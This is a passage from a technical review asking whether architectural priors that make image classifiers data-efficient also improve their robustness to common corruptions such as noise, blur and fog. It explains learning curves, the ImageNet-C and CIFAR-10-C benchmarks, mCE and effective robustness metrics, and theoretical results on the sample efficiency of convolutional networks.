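# Data efficiency and corruption robustness in image classifiers: whether one architectural change improves both

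## Data efficiency, corruption robustness and why they might be linked

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks trained on images that people have labelled. A network is data-efficient if it needs few training images to reach a given accuracy on clean test images, and corruption-robust if it still classifies correctly when noise, blur, fog or heavy compression has degraded the image. Some changes to a network's structure improve data efficiency, but it is much less obvious whether they also improve corruption robustness.

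### Layers, architectures and inductive biases

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the result on, usually after a simple nonlinear step. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the correct labels, computes a penalty called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times. The architecture, meaning the layers and how they connect, stays fixed during training.

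In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input, with a separate weight for each pair. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, perhaps three pixels by three, across the image, so each output depends only on a small neighbourhood (locality). It applies the same few weights at every position (weight sharing). The layer is also equivariant to translation. If a cat moves ten pixels to the left, the features that respond to it move left by a matching amount. Romero (2024) argues in *The Good, the Efficient and the Inductive Biases* that a fully connected layer has to learn the same feature afresh at each position, so for an image of N by N pixels it needs on the order of N² times as many weights, and as many more examples, as a convolutional layer. The figure for examples comes from a scaling argument, not a measurement, but the direction is clear enough.

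Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) are built mainly from convolutional layers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced their main alternative, the vision transformer. The transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and adds a second, learned vector that marks the patch's position. Self-attention layers then update each patch's vector with a weighted sum over all the patches, where the weights depend on how similar the patches are to one another. Any patch can therefore draw on any other from the first layer onward. Before training, however, the position vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn from the images which patches are neighbours.

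CNNs and vision transformers differ in inductive bias, which is whatever makes a network favour some solutions over others before it receives any data. CNNs are strongly biased towards local, position-independent features, and vision transformers only weakly. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) describes vision transformers as data-hungry for that reason when the model or the dataset is small, although large ones can learn the missing biases from enough images. *ConViT* (d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off in which built-in constraints guarantee decent performance from little data but may limit what the network can achieve with a lot. The paper's own network falls between the two designs. Most of its attention layers start out imitating convolutions, and a learned gate lets each part of a layer stop doing so if something else suits the data better.

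Architectural changes include replacing convolution with attention, adding a layer and replacing a learned filter with a fixed one. Collecting more images, training first on another dataset, choosing a different loss and training for longer are not architectural changes. Neither is data augmentation, which randomly alters training images (by cropping or mirroring them, for instance) to give the network more variety. The distinction matters because augmentation also introduces an inductive bias. For example, adding mirrored copies of each photograph pushes the network to treat left and right alike without changing any layer.

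*Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (Bruintjes, Lengyel et al., 2025) reviews a series of competitions in which entrants had to train from scratch without outside data. The classification task provided 50 images for each of 1,000 classes. The organisers hoped to encourage new ways of building prior knowledge into networks, but the successful entries mostly combined many different models and used heavy data augmentation. No classification entry introduced a new method based on prior knowledge, though the winners in 2021 and 2022 used BlurPool, an existing layer that strengthens translation equivariance. A good score from few images is therefore little evidence about the architecture unless the comparison holds everything else fixed.

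### Measuring data efficiency with a learning curve

A learning curve plots test accuracy against the number of training examples. (Many people use the term for a plot of accuracy against training time, which is a different thing.) Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it in terms of error:

$$\bar{R}_n(A) = \mathbb{E}_{S_n \sim P^n}\, R(A(S_n))$$

Here $S_n$ is a training set of $n$ examples drawn at random from a distribution $P$, $A(S_n)$ is the model that learning algorithm $A$ produces from it, and $R$ is that model's error rate on new examples from $P$. The expectation averages over many possible training sets, since a single small sample may give an unusually low or high error. Accuracy is one minus this error. Viering and Loog warn that the best training settings can depend strongly on $n$, so tuning them once and reusing them at every size will produce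 a misleading curve.

To read data efficiency off the curve, one fixes an accuracy and looks up the number of images needed to reach it. Suppose model A reaches 60% accuracy from 2,000 images and model B from 3,000. At that accuracy A needs a third fewer. But suppose the two curves continue like this:

| Target accuracy | Images model A needs | Images model B needs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2,000 | 3,000 |
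| 70% | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 75% | 12,000 | 9,000 |
| 80% | never reaches it | 15,000 |

At 75% accuracy, B needs a quarter fewer images than A, and A cannot reach 80% with any number of images. A claim that one architecture is "more data-efficient" than another is therefore incomplete without a target accuracy.

Learning curves often cross on real data. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of a simple statistical model with a more flexible one in which the curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with the simple model doing better on small samples. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a vision transformer and a CNN with similar computing requirements on subsets of a very large image collection. The transformer did much worse with 9 million images and better with 90 million or more. Those sizes are far above the low-data regime, which usually means 100 to 10,000 labelled images, but gaps can narrow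 there too. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fully-Connected Layers for Low-Data Regimes*, Kocsis, Súkeník and colleagues (2022) found that the gain from extra fully connected layers shrank as the number of labelled images grew.

Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, offer a compact way to describe such cases. They summarise a curve by the error $e_N$ at the full training size $N$ and by a slope $\beta_N$, which they call data-reliance. If the amount of data changes by a factor $d$, the predicted error is

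$$\tilde{e}(dN) = e_N + \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} - 1\right)\beta_N$$

Testing two models only at full size can miss differences that appear with less or more data. If both have 30% error at full size, but one has a data-reliance of 10 points and the other 20, the formula gives errors of 40% and 50% with a quarter of the data, and 25% and 20% with four times the data.

More data does not always help. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) examined learning curves for many algorithms on tabular data and found that about 14% of the curves either got worse somewhere with more data or broke the expected pattern of diminishing returns. For networks of fully connected layers, the share was about 28%. If accuracy rises, dips and rises again, it can pass the same level more than once, so the number of images needed to reach that level has no single value. The study does not show how often this happens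 with image classifiers, but the possibility is a reason to look at the whole curve.

### What corruption robustness means

A common corruption is a degradation that arises without regard to the model under test. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, give everyday causes for the ones they study: low light produces noise, a moving camera produces motion blur, ice crystals on the lens produce frost, and file compression leaves artefacts of its own. Each can be mild or severe, and the standard benchmarks, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, grade severity from 1 to 5. Hendrycks and Dietterich define the corruption robustness of a classifier $f$ as

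$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

Corruption robustness is how often a classifier still returns the correct label $y$ for a test image $x$ after a corruption $c$ from the set $C$ is applied, averaged over images and corruptions. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) adopts a definition in which the training images contain none of these corruptions, so they appear only at test time.

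Several other problems go by similar names. Adversarial inputs are images that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, to make one particular model fail, so adversarial robustness concerns the worst case within a small budget of change, where corruption robustness concerns the average case. Label noise means wrong labels in the training set. It can do surprisingly little harm at scale: *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports a vision transformer whose accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, did not fall with 50% incorrect labels. (It rose slightly, probably because the experimental design also gave the model more training computation.)

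Training on corrupted images is another case, and the easiest to confuse with corruption robustness. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026), fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits so noisy that a person could hardly recognise them still classified 80% to 90% of clean digits correctly. Corruption robustness is the reverse, the ability to classify corrupted images after training on clean ones. Some experiments do add noise to the training set to try to make a classifier more robust, as in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), but they change the data rather than the architecture.

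Any link between data efficiency and robustness depends on how robustness is defined. Suppose one model scores 80% on clean images and 60% on corrupted ones, while another scores 65% and 55%. The first is more robust by the definition above, but *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) defines robustness as keeping corrupted performance close to clean performance, which makes the second more robust. An architecture that gets more from a fixed set of images has higher clean accuracy, which tends to raise corrupted accuracy too. Some rise in corrupted accuracy is therefore unsurprising, and it is harder to establish whether the architecture adds anything beyond that.

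In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) handle this problem for language models by comparing models that are equally accurate on familiar data. The model that needed fewer training examples is more data-efficient, and the one that is more accurate on unfamiliar data is more robust. Because two models rarely have exactly the same accuracy, they train each model on samples of many sizes and interpolate between the results.

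### Two opposed expectations

The hope is that a good inductive bias steers a network towards stable features, which help with both data efficiency and corruption robustness. In a small training set, most photographs of ships might happen to have a bright strip along the top edge. A fully connected network can give those pixels large, separate weights. A convolutional layer has no separate weights for the top edge, so it cannot use the strip as easily and relies more on the hull and the mast. Those features also generalise from fewer photographs, and they are more likely to remain detectable when frost is added to the image. Liu and colleagues describe a related mechanism that does not depend on architecture, in which a model trained on fewer examples has had less opportunity to learn the accidental patterns of one dataset.

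*The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) predicts that, within one task, more efficient systems should lose less performance when the data shift. A correlation below 0.2 across at least 50 trained variants would count against this prediction. The paper defines efficiency more broadly than the number of training images, so even a clear success would support only a claim related to the one about data efficiency.

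A prior that improves data efficiency could instead make a classifier less robust to corruption. The prior reduces the data a network needs by ruling out solutions based on an assumption about images, so it helps only where that assumption holds. For example, fine differences between neighbouring pixels may be informative in clean photographs, and a network that relies on this assumption may learn quickly. But noise adds meaningless differences, and blur removes informative ones. Tests on clean images would not reveal this weakness, because the assumption holds there as well as it did in training.

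Related research offers some support for both views but doesn't settle the question. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) reports that training methods designed to save data and computation leave vision and language models more vulnerable to adversarial and privacy attacks. This supports the pessimistic view only by analogy, because the findings concern training methods and attacks rather than architecture and image corruption.

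*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) finds that robustness came mainly from the varied image styles in the training data, and that the networks' preference for shape was largely a by-product. This weakens the once plausible idea that networks relying on an object's shape would cope better with corruption than ordinary CNNs, which rely more on texture. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021) recounts that training with edge maps gave the strongest preference for shape, but training with stylised images gave the best results on common corruptions.

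Language experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that data efficiency and robustness have no general link. They tried three ways of improving data efficiency on 14 datasets. Larger models needed fewer examples on every task, but became more robust on average only in sentiment analysis. When trained on single sentences and tested on whole paragraphs, the larger models were more data-efficient but less robust, which the researchers attribute to the difference in length. Only one of the three interventions, model size, changes the architecture, and longer text is a very different shift from blur in photographs. Still, the results show that a finding about one intervention or one kind of shift may not hold for another.

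### Where data are scarce and images degraded

The answer matters most to people who have few labelled images and little control over image quality. Medical imaging is the usual example. Expert labels are expensive, privacy rules restrict sharing and, as Romero notes, protocols vary between institutions and devices. Wang and colleagues describe the typical failure, in which a model trained on one hospital's images may not perform accurately on images from another hospital's equipment. *X-Distill* (2026) lists medical diagnostics and manufacturing quality control among the fields where CNNs remain popular because large labelled datasets are often unavailable. If architectures that need less data are also more robust, these users get both benefits from the same choice. If they are less robust, choosing a network by its accuracy on a small, clean test set will favour the wrong one.

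*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) gives early evidence on this question by comparing four architectures in a low-data regime. On the datasets of blood cells, tissue slides and breast scans, the four ranked the same on corrupted images as on clean ones, which is encouraging for anyone who has to choose by clean accuracy. But the better architectures did not necessarily lose less under corruption. On the blood cells, the three stronger networks each lost between 0.037 and 0.038 of their score, while the weakest, which had a much lower clean score, lost 0.018.

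## How corruption robustness is measured

Most research on corruption robustness uses ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10-C, or later test sets built the same way. A program degrades every image in an ordinary test set by a known amount and keeps the label unchanged, so any loss of accuracy comes from the degradation. Scoring the results is harder, because researchers use several scores, and which of two networks is rated more robust can depend on the score used.

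### The original test sets

ImageNet-C starts from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which fall into 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich corrupted them in 15 ways, in four groups, and designed one extra type for each group:

| Group | Main types | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
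| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise sets scattered pixels to wrong values, as bit errors can. Elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small regions of the image, and spatter imitates rain or mud on the lens. Each type has five severities, so the 15 main types give 75 corrupted copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Some effects vary at random from image to image, so no two photographs get the same fog.

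Researchers must not train networks on the test corruptions, and those who do should say so clearly. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow training with cropping, mirroring and other distortions, such as uniform noise. The four extra corruption types are for tuning, so a researcher can check a new method on speckle noise without fitting it to the three noises in the main test. The rule matters because a network can learn to handle one corruption but improve little on the rest. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one kind of blur did not carry over to other kinds.

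CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same corruptions to the 10,000 test images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in 10 and 100 classes. Tiny ImageNet-C applies them to a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. These smaller sets suit low-data experiments, which involve training many networks on samples of different sizes.

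Wang and colleagues list 15 corruption types for ImageNet-C and 19 for the CIFAR versions, which add four extra types. Nineteen types at five severities make 95 test sets of 10,000 images each, so CIFAR-10-C results are often averaged over 95 sets. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) averages over all 19 types, while *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes the CIFAR benchmarks as having 15. Averages over 15 and 19 types are not interchangeable, because a network may do unusually well or badly on the extra four.

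The file format can affect a score. The published ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a "noise" image also has slight compression damage. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) corrupted their images in memory instead, and warn in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that the choice can change results, especially for corruptions that alter fine detail.

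### Corruption error and its relative version

Corruption types differ in difficulty. Fog often obscures an object more than a change in brightness does, so a plain average of errors would depend heavily on the hardest types. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide each network's error by that of AlexNet, an influential CNN from 2012. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

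$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this ratio over the 15 main corruption types, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

The relative version first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so that it measures the rise in error:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

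Its average over corruption types is the relative mCE. Suppose AlexNet has a clean error of 40% and a newer network 20%, and that a benchmark contains only two corruptions:

| Corruption | AlexNet's error | New network's error | CE | Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 80% | 60% | 75 | 100 |
| Brightness | 50% | 25% | 50 | 50 |
| Mean | | | 62.5 | 75 |

In fog, the new network makes a quarter fewer mistakes than AlexNet, so its CE is lower. But both networks' error rates rise by 40 points, so its relative CE is no better. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real networks. ResNet-50, a much more accurate CNN than AlexNet, had an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that gains in clean accuracy explained most of the progress since AlexNet.

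Relative scores also have a weakness, because they average ratios. If a corruption lowers AlexNet's accuracy by one point and another network's by three, the ratio is 300%, and it has the same weight in the mean as the ratio for a corruption that lowers both by 40 points. In *MedMNIST-C*, a benchmark of corrupted medical images, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) report a case where this seems to matter. VGG16, another older CNN, has a worse relative error than AlexNet, at 114, which they describe as a severe drop in performance. But its average balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally, fell by 14.6 points, from 80.5% to 65.9%, while AlexNet's fell by 15.8. Raw accuracies are therefore worth checking before reading much into a relative mCE.

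### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, offer a way to separate robustness from clean accuracy. They measure how far a network exceeds the level its clean accuracy predicts, and call this effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the altered one, and $\beta$ is a baseline fitted to existing networks. To find it, Taori and colleagues took 78 ImageNet models with no special robustness training and plotted each model's two accuracies against each other. They rescaled both axes with the logit function and fitted a straight line, which amounts to

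$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x) = a \,\text{logit}(x) + b, \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. A network on the fitted line has an effective robustness of zero.

A method can raise effective robustness and still be useless if it lowers both accuracies but lowers clean accuracy more. Taori and colleagues therefore also compute relative robustness (unrelated to relative mCE), which is the change in $\text{acc}_2$ that a method produces in a given network. They argue that a useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

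The result depends on which networks define the baseline. Taori and colleagues note that other kinds of shift may follow other trends, and that the baseline may depend on properties such as architecture. A line fitted to networks trained on all 1.28 million ImageNet images may not describe networks trained on 1,000 CIFAR images, so a low-data study needs its own line.

### One experiment, three answers

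Suppose a researcher trains two networks on the same 1,000 images from ten classes. Network A is an ordinary CNN, and network B is the same CNN with one architectural change. B reaches higher clean accuracy, so it is more data-efficient at this training size.

| | Network A | Network B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 50% | 58% | B |
| Corrupted accuracy | 35% | 40% | B |
| Points lost to corruption | 15 | 18 | A |
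| Share of clean accuracy retained | 70% | 69% | Nearly equal |

Whether data efficiency appears to bring robustness depends on the measure. B classifies more of the corrupted images correctly than A, but it also loses more percentage points of accuracy under corruption, and the two models retain almost the same share of their clean accuracy. The mCE will tend to favour B, whose error on corrupted images is 60% against A's 65%, while the relative mCE will tend to favour A. A paper could report any one of these results truthfully and give readers a different impression than if it had reported another.

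The gap of one percentage point in the share retained is also too small to mean much. When Mintun and colleagues trained the same network ten times on all of CIFAR-10, its average error on CIFAR-10-C had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and small training sets usually produce more variation. The gap also disappears if we count only accuracy above the 10% that random guessing achieves with ten classes. A then keeps 25 of 40 points and B keeps 30 of 48, both 62.5%.

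Points lost is the most misleading of these measures when networks are weak. A program that answers "cat" to every image scores 10% on both clean and corrupted images, so it loses no points. A milder form of this effect may explain why the weakest network lost the fewest points on blood-cell images in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*.

Effective robustness alone can't determine whether B is more robust than A, because the result depends on the slope of the baseline. If the baseline passes through A with a slope of 1 on the logit scale, it predicts a corrupted accuracy of 42.6% for a network with B's clean accuracy, which is 2.6 points higher than B's actual corrupted accuracy. If the slope is 0.5, it predicts 38.8%, which is 1.2 points lower.

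B is the better choice for poor-quality photographs, since it classifies more of them correctly. Showing that the architectural change itself adds robustness requires a comparison at equal clean accuracy, as Liu and colleagues made for language models. One could train B on few enough images that its clean accuracy drops to 50%, then test it on the corrupted set. A result of 35% would mean that B's earlier advantage came entirely from its higher clean accuracy, while 38% would suggest some added robustness. The comparison is imperfect because the two networks would have trained on different amounts of data, which may itself affect robustness.

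### Opposite effects inside one average

An average over 15 corruptions can hide large differences between them. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, SqueezeNet, a CNN designed to be very small, had an mCE of 104.4, slightly worse than AlexNet. Its corruption error was 97 on fog and 134 on JPEG compression. It might therefore be a marginally better choice than AlexNet for a roadside camera in fog, but a much worse choice for heavily compressed web images.

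Mintun and colleagues found that the effect of Patch Gaussian, an augmentation method that adds noise to square patches of the training images, varied widely between corruptions. It lowered a network's average error on a new set of ten corruptions from 27.1% to 23.8%. On one type of noise the error fell from 42.9% to 9.0%, but on chromatic aberration, which produces coloured fringes, it rose from 42.9% to 59.5%. Architectural changes could easily have similarly uneven effects. A layer that smooths its input might suppress noise, but it can't restore detail that blur has removed.

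Results also depend on which severity levels are tested. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses only severity 5, following earlier work on networks that adapt to new data while in use. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object completely. If one network is more accurate under mild corruption and another under severe corruption, these two protocols would rank them in opposite orders. Severity 5 is a particular problem for networks trained on few images, because their accuracy on clean images is already low and severe corruption can push them all close to chance, where differences between architectures disappear.

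The 15 corruption types are not independent tests. Three of them are noise, so noise gets a fifth of the weight in the mCE regardless of how often cameras encounter it. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in photographs, compared how models ranked under different corruptions. The median correlation between rankings was 0.66 for corruptions in the same family and 0.51 for corruptions in different families, but the highest correlation, 0.94, was between lens flare and haze, which belong to different families. A family average may therefore combine effects with little in common.

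*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) criticises corruption benchmarks for grouping effects by benchmark design instead of by how images form. For example, Hendrycks and Dietterich class brightness as weather, since daylight varies, while Wang and colleagues class it as digital. A claim that an architecture "helps with weather" can therefore depend on which classification the researcher used.

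### When training images resemble the test corruptions

Keeping the exact test corruptions out of training does not guarantee a fair test. In one experiment, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with various augmentations, none of which included motion blur, and then tested them on motion blur. Some of the augmentations overlaid shifted copies of an image, which produced an effect very like motion blur, and networks trained with these did much better than the baseline. Augmentations that changed only colour did not help.

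They then tried all 512 combinations of nine simple image transformations. To gauge how closely a combination resembled a corruption, they passed altered images through a trained network, recorded how its features changed, and measured the distance between the corruption's effect and that of the nearest augmentation. For 12 of the 15 corruption types, this distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error, so closer augmentations tended to produce fewer mistakes.

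ImageNet-C-bar (written ImageNet-$\bar{C}$) addresses this overlap. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, with the average difficulty matched for a network trained in the ordinary way. The results for a ResNet-50 show how much of an apparent gain can depend on the choice of test:

| Augmentation in training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar |
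|---|---|---|
| Default only | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian score equally well on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, AugMix keeps more than half of its advantage over the default, while Patch Gaussian's advantage shrinks to about one point. Five other models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, which suggests that the new corruptions are not simply harder.

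A comparison of architectures should hold the augmentation fixed, but published scores often come from networks trained with different augmentation. Hendrycks and Dietterich gave ResNet-50 an mCE of 76.7 in 2019, while Wang and colleagues report 68.0 for a ResNet-50 with a higher clean accuracy. The architecture is the same, so the difference presumably comes from training, and it is larger than many of the differences that papers attribute to architecture.

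Some studies also break the original rule by training on the test corruptions. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) found 18 studies that included corruptions in training, and in 10 of them the training corruptions appeared to match the test ones. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, includes a CIFAR-10-C entry trained with Gaussian noise, with a note that this is one of the test corruptions.

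Networks trained on billions of web images raise a similar problem on a larger scale. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that these collections already contain blurred, noisy and compressed pictures, so a good score on ImageNet-C no longer shows that a network can handle unfamiliar images. They propose a replacement benchmark with six deliberately artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. The scores of nine web-trained models had a standard deviation of about 27 points on the new benchmark, compared with an average of 10 on older ones. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers.

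This objection is much weaker for a network trained from scratch on a few thousand clean photographs. Those photographs contain little fog or compression damage, so ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C still test how well the network handles unfamiliar corruptions, as intended. The objection does apply to low-data studies that start from a network pretrained on web images.

### Synthetic and real degradation

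Simulated corruptions such as fog only approximate real conditions. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, object that the original corruptions in ImageNet-C treat an image as flat. Its motion blur affects the whole picture equally, although when a real camera moves, nearby objects blur more than distant ones. Most of their 20 corruptions use the distance to each part of the scene, so fog thickens further from the camera and a lens can focus on the foreground while the background blurs. Ordinary photographs don't record distance, so for ImageNet-3DCC, the version for classifiers, Kar and colleagues estimated it with a separate neural network.

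General trends on ImageNet-3DCC were similar to those on ImageNet-C, but not identical. For example, one training method that beat AugMix on ImageNet-C only equalled it on ImageNet-3DCC. To check realism, Kar and colleagues compared their focus effects with those from Adobe After Effects, a professional editing program, and found a correlation of 0.80 between the errors the two caused. This supports the quality of their simulation, although After Effects also simulates these effects.

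MedMNIST-C tests robustness on medical images, where corruptions such as snow and fog don't occur. Di Salvo and colleagues took 12 medical datasets covering nine kinds of imaging and chose corruptions to suit each. Tissue slides get air bubbles and stain deposits, skin photographs get the dark corners that a dermatoscope leaves, and breast ultrasound gets speckle noise. The training sets range from 546 images to more than 165,000, so the benchmark covers part of the low-data regime, although all the tested networks were pretrained on ImageNet. The architectures ranked differently than on ImageNet-C, and Di Salvo and colleagues suggest that training set size may be one reason.

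It is harder to establish whether robustness to synthetic corruptions predicts robustness to real ones. Taori and colleagues compared effective robustness on synthetic corruptions with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to reproduce the original ImageNet test set. Among models with special robustness training or extra data, the correlation was only 0.24. This is good evidence that corruption robustness doesn't extend to every change in the data. It is weaker evidence about real fog or blur, because the photographs in ImageNetV2 aren't degraded.

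Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared real and synthetic corruptions more directly, using street scenes photographed in bad weather. Average performance on the two was strongly correlated, which suggests that synthetic corruptions are a reasonable stand-in when the real degradation resembles the simulated one. The models in that study perform segmentation, which means labelling every pixel, so the result may not hold for classifiers.

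Mintun and colleagues had proposed much the same condition to explain why earlier studies disagreed. They suggested that robustness to synthetic corruptions should carry over to real ones where the two look alike, and otherwise probably not. *CrowdCC* tries to make its rain and snow look real by adjusting them until certain image statistics fall within the range seen in real bad-weather photographs. The paper notes that this does not check whether models rank in the same order on synthetic and real weather.

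### Recent practice and scores

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports clean accuracy along with mCE on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar, ImageNet-3DCC and a corrupted version of ImageNetV2. Using several benchmarks makes it harder for a method to score well by resembling one set of corruptions. *BIRD* (2025) instead splits the original corruption types, making one network robust to the 15 main types, transferring that robustness to a second network, and testing the second network on the four extra types.

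Wang and colleagues found that many methods have no reported mCE, which makes them difficult to compare. The most useful results a study can publish are its clean accuracy and its accuracy on each corruption at each severity. Readers can use these to calculate corrupted accuracy, points lost and share retained, as well as the mCE if they have the baseline network's errors.

On CIFAR-10-C, the best corrupted accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard is 92.78%, compared with 73.46% for a network with standard training. The standard network's clean accuracy is 94.78%, so it loses about 21 points on corrupted images, while the leading entries lose about four. The newest entries date from 2022, so the list is more useful as a reference point than as a record of the current state of the art. Most of the top methods changed the training, or combined and pruned several networks, without introducing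 a new kind of layer.

*DINOv3* (2025) reports a corruption score of 19.6 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, compared with 24.1 for its predecessor DINOv2. Both networks learned from images without human labels, and the researchers then trained only a simple classifier on top. SigLIP 2, which learned from images paired with text, scored 30.0 even though its clean accuracy was slightly higher than DINOv3's (89.1% against 88.4%). Networks with almost the same clean accuracy can therefore differ greatly on corrupted images, but these networks differ in size and training data as well as design, so the gap can't be attributed to architecture.

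## What theory predicts

In theory, a prior that fits the task reduces the number of training images a network needs, and the reduction can be calculated for simple models. Whether the same prior helps with corrupted images depends on which parts of the signal it discards and which parts the corruption damages.

### Why a correct prior saves data

Training is a search through the functions that a network can compute. Each labelled image is evidence against the functions that misclassify it. If every label eliminated half of the remaining functions, about 10 labels would single out one function from 1,000, and about 20 would single out one from a million. A prior reduces the number of labelled images needed by ruling out some functions before training, provided it doesn't rule out the right one.

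The number of functions a network can represent doesn't fully explain the advantage of convolution, however. In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) point out that a wide enough fully connected network can imitate any CNN by setting some weights to zero and making others equal. The advantage must therefore come from the architecture and the training algorithm together.

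Their proof relies on a symmetry of ordinary training. If we treat an image of $d$ pixels as a point in $d$-dimensional space, we can rotate all the training and test points about the origin in the same way. (This mixes pixel values together, unlike turning a photograph on its side.) After the rotation, a fully connected network that starts from random Gaussian weights and learns by standard gradient descent is just as likely to make any given set of predictions as before. It therefore learns the real task no more easily than a rotated version of it, and needs enough examples to distinguish all the versions.

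In the simplest example, each input is a list of $d$ numbers that are all zero except one, which is +1 or −1, and the label is its sign. With fewer than $d/2$ training examples, at least half of the possible test inputs have their non-zero number in a position that was zero in every training example. These inputs are at right angles to all the training examples, so the network can only guess their labels, and its overall error rate is at least 25%.

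The main result concerns a harder task, deciding whether the first half of the numbers has a larger sum of squares than the second half. Fully connected networks need on the order of $d^2$ examples to get below a certain error rate, while a small CNN needs a number that does not grow with $d$. The number of distinguishable rotated versions of this task grows exponentially with $d^2$, and each label gives at most one bit of information, so ruling out the wrong versions takes on the order of $d^2$ labels.

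The gap is smaller for Adam, a training algorithm that breaks the rotation symmetry by adjusting the step size for each weight separately. Even with Adam, a fully connected network starts with no information about which pixels are neighbours. Li and colleagues consider a task in which the network must distinguish two adjacent white pixels from two separated ones in a strip of $d$ pixels. A fully connected network needs at least $d/10$ examples to reach an error of 25%, or 100 examples for a strip of 1,000 pixels. A two-layer CNN that fits its training examples has a 95% chance of learning the task perfectly from seven examples.

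These tasks are artificial, and the size of the gap on real photographs could be quite different. One experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs, but with an artificial label that indicated which of two colour channels had the larger values overall. CNNs consistently did better than fully connected networks on this task.

For symmetries, the saving has an exact formula in a simple case. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, study linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of $d$ input numbers. They assume that the correct answer does not change under some symmetry, such as reordering the inputs. They fit an ordinary model to $n$ examples, then average its predictions over all the transformations in the symmetry. When $n > d+1$, averaging reduces the expected squared error by

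$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\dim A}{n-d-1}$$

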